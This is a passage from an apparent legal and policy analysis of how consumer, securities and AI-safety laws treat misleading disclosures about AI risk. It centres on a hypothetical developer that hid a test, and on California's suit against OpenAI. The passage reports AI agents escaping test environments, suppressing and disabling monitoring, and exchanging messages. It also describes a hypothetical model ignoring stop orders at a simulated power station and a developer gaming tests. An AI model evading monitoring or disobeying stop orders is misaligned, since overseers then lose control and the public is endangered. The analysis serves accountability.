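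### Consumers and the public

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent. An electricity company that bought Harbor after reading about its obedience in offices would have a good complaint, though Northfield would answer that it had named the kind of task it tested. The rule against deception would do little to help people injured in a blackout, because they would not be Northfield's customers.

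The FTC's case against Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners, is a close precedent because it concerned safety. In 2024 the agency alleged that Evolv exaggerated how reliably its scanners detected weapons in schools. One scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking a later order or a specific rule.

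Regulators could treat the word "safe" the way greenwashing law treats "green". The FTC's Green Guides advise companies not to call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" without explaining what they mean, because customers will read more into the word than the company can prove. The guides are not binding, but the FTC uses them when it decides whom to pursue. In 2022 Walmart and Kohl's agreed to pay a combined $5.5 million for selling rayon textiles as environmentally friendly bamboo.

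European law deals with true but misleading statements more directly. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company can mislead consumers through its overall presentation "even if the information is factually correct". A newer directive, which has applied to companies since 27 September 2026, bans generic environmental claims that a company can't support with recognised excellent performance, and claims about a whole product when the benefit concerns only part of it. The second ban would have constrained Royal Caribbean, the cruise line that advertised equipment fitted to only a few of its ships. No equivalent bans exist for claims about AI safety, so a consumer authority would have to use the general law.

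On 30 September 2026 a senior official confirmed that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency had opened the inquiry that summer. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies advertised with what they knew. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found a violation. The subpoenas are the latest step the agency has confirmed.

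State governments have gone further. On 14 October eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. They want penalties and changes to the company's safety practices, and Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had added parental controls and age-based protections. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states did not wait for federal AI rules.

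### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit is the closest thing so far to a legal test of selective disclosure about loss of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments with constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. In August, a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) had similarly accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was actually secure or isolated.

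Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed 27, or at most a third. The figures don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. The gap would be less damaging if they were trivial, or if OpenAI found them only when the state asked it to search its records.

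The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behaviour, which included publishing technical and independent reports. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The state still has to prove its allegations in court.

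California brought the case under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice can be "fraudulent" under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, a small sum for OpenAI, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In an earlier case, California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for marketing that omitted serious risks of its pelvic mesh implants.

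### Laws on AI safety

The cover of the complaint does not cite SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

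SB 53's rule on statements is broader. It bars frontier developers from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks that their models pose, or about how they manage those risks. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. The law exempts a statement only if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive's honest but careless claim would not be protected.

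The act does not define "materially". Securities law's "reasonable investor" test is little help, because SB 53 protects the public, so a court would have to decide whose judgement counts. Northfield could also argue that a sentence about office tasks isn't about catastrophic risk. The state would reply that obeying stop orders is the main safeguard against loss of control, and that Northfield knew Harbor had ignored them at a simulated power station. Northfield might also be liable if its required summary of risk assessments left out the second test, since that omission would be hard to defend.

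The first public dispute under SB 53 was about conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

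OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified it in the model's system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing, although OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before releasing the model.

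Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the dispute has no known official outcome. OpenAI's defence depends on the wording of a document that OpenAI wrote. SB 53 makes safety frameworks binding but lets each company choose what to promise, so a company that makes vague promises faces less legal risk than one that commits to precise thresholds.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation also limits SB 53's effect. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1 million every 16 minutes. The law sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that make misleading statements.

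New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from "knowingly" making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about its required documents. Proving that a developer acted knowingly is harder than proving anything SB 53 requires, but the word "omissions" describes Northfield's conduct exactly. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. Her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. WXXI News reports that the act takes effect on 1 January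 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, which could address a weakness of the other two laws, because a regulator who sees only a company's own summary cannot tell which tests are missing.

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with what developers tell regulators. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently answers a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Since August 2026, the maximum fine has been 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the rule covers "incomplete" information, Northfield could be liable if the Commission had asked for all its tests of human control and received only the first.

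Developers can show they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks. The public may see only a summary, and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. So although Europe has the strongest penalty for concealment among these laws, people outside government may learn little more than they do now.

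The table applies the rules to Northfield's statement about stop orders. Northfield's best general defence is that it told readers the test involved office tasks, and a court could accept that.

| Rule | Northfield's weak point | Its best specific defence | What it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | It brought up stop orders and hid the worse result | It did not mean to mislead and was not reckless | Investors' losses and SEC penalties |
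| Section 11, if the statement is in the prospectus | Honest mistakes still count | The second test was not material | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price |
| FTC Act | Electricity companies would expect the result to apply to them | Customers would not read it that way | Usually nothing until it breaks an order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The public is likely to be deceived | The same | Up to $2,500 per violation |
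| SB 53 | The hidden test concerned possible catastrophe | It acted reasonably and in good faith | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | It gave the Commission an incomplete answer | The Commission never asked | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

If Northfield had published neither result, most of these rules would not apply. Only a duty to report would cover that case, so proposals for new rules focus on such duties.

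### Proposals for company filings

Strauss and colleagues want to use the system that already makes companies report to investors. They looked at more than 7,800 notices about AI that companies had filed on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce significant events, and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. They propose four changes:

- The SEC would explain which AI risks and incidents are material.
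- Companies would report material AI incidents on Form 8-K and discuss their management of AI risk every year in Form 10-K.
- The SEC would keep prosecuting AI washing and other false claims.
- Congress would reverse parts of a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, that let large companies stay private for longer and so avoid public reporting.

Strauss and colleagues take as their model the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a listed company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They think the rule has worked, making reports faster and more comparable. It followed twelve years of guidance, so companies had time to prepare.

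An equivalent rule for AI would have made little difference in the Hugging Face incident, even if OpenAI had been a listed company, because OpenAI announced its role sooner than the rule would have required. The messages that its agents began exchanging in May probably wouldn't have counted as material. The four-day deadline also starts only when the company itself decides that an incident is material.

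In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) deliberately leave runaway superintelligence out of their proposal, arguing that corporate filings should cover the ordinary pressures of competition instead. Materiality suits that view because it measures effects on a company's customers and earnings, but it is a poor standard for a disaster that harms people who own no shares.

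*Unmitigated?*, a paper by MIT researchers, proposes that every company report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others chosen for its industry and its role in developing or using AI, and say which precautions address each one. A hospital that uses an AI model to diagnose skin cancer would report whether the model is less accurate on darker skin, while a retailer using the same model to inspect returned goods would report on fraud. Frontier developers would presumably have to cover misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

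If every developer has to report on a fixed list of risks, including evasion of human control, a blank entry is conspicuous, and customers don't have to guess whether the company considered that risk. A company also can't improve its count by splitting one easy test into eleven. But it could still fill every entry with reassurances, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may disclose a risk as "symbolic compliance" without doing much about it. The Hiroshima AI Process framework, an existing international reporting scheme, is voluntary, and nobody verifies what companies submit.

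### Auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers

An outside audit could expose some empty reassurances. An auditor with access to the test records would see that Northfield had run two tests of stop orders and published one. As in Dye's model, revealing only that the unpublished test exists would put pressure on Northfield to publish it.

Audits have weaknesses too. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can influence how closely the auditor looks, and AI auditors have no settled standards like those accountants use. If an auditor checks only whether Northfield followed its safety framework, the company could pass with a weak framework. Governments are still starting to require audits for particular harms. In September 2026 California passed a law that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy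 Regulation*.

An embedded evaluator would work inside a developer and could watch tests as they happen, instead of examining records months later. ANI reported that Amodei proposed this for the industry in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the agents' messages at OpenAI in May. The arrangement's value depends on details such as who can dismiss the evaluator, which rooms and records are off limits, and whether the evaluator may warn the public. An evaluator who works beside the staff every day may also come to share their assumptions.

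Whistleblowers can reveal results that a company has kept even from auditors. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections address a real problem. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the terms. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to come forward.

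SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, while the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A safety researcher who reports a frontier developer may give up a well-paid career. Few people at the company may know about a hidden result, which would make an anonymous source easier to identify.

### What compulsory climate disclosure achieved

Britain has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. Downar and colleagues (2021), whose study *Unmitigated?* cites, compared these companies with similar European companies that did not have to report. After the mandate, the British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. Their gross profit margins did not change significantly, so the reductions do not seem to have been very expensive.

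The result is surprising because much of the information was already public. Europe's carbon market required large industrial sites to have their emissions independently checked, and the figures were published. The British rule made companies add up their emissions and report the total to their shareholders. Disclosure apparently changed conduct partly by bringing known facts to people whose opinions managers cared about.

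In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Yang, Muller and Liang studied power plants that had to report their emissions to the US government. The plants cut their emission rates by about 7%, but companies that also owned plants that did not have to report moved some emissions there. An AI developer could similarly publish careful tests of the models it sells while doing its riskiest work with models that only its staff use.

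The British result may not transfer to AI for two other reasons. First, a manager who wants to emit less carbon dioxide can buy a more efficient boiler and see emissions fall the following year. A developer that has to publish how often its model disobeys stop orders can lower that rate by making the model safer, but also by choosing an easier test or training the model on examples that resemble the test. Second, emissions add up steadily, so an 8% cut is worth having. With catastrophic risk, better scores on frequent, minor failures may not mean that the rare failure that matters most is any less likely.

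The British companies were also competing with one another on efficiency, and using less fuel often lowers costs. By contrast, a frontier developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay a product while its rivals continue. Disclosing the danger could lead customers, insurers and governments to press the developer to accept that delay, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

### How liability can make companies say less

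Tougher penalties don't necessarily produce more information. A developer that publishes a precise result can be sued if the result is wrong or incomplete. It can reduce that danger by publishing a vague warning instead, or nothing when the law allows it. Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash predicted that penalties for partial disclosure would lead some companies to disclose nothing, and the rule in *Macquarie* gives lawyers the same reason to advise against partial disclosure.

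According to the Associated Press, the evidence Bonta cites in California's lawsuit includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state had good reason to use both, because they are relevant to whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. But a lawyer at another developer might conclude that such research should stay private.

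Lawmakers can reduce this effect by penalising companies that fail to report at least as heavily as those that report imperfectly. They can also protect honest errors, as SB 53 does. Under its good-faith exception, Northfield could publish an uncertain estimate of Harbor's dangers, give its reasons, and correct the estimate later. But a dishonest company can claim good faith too, and a prosecutor would then need internal messages or a witness to show otherwise.

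OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation, including security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Continuing oversight would matter most for models that never reach customers, because SB 53 ties its main public report to a model's release.
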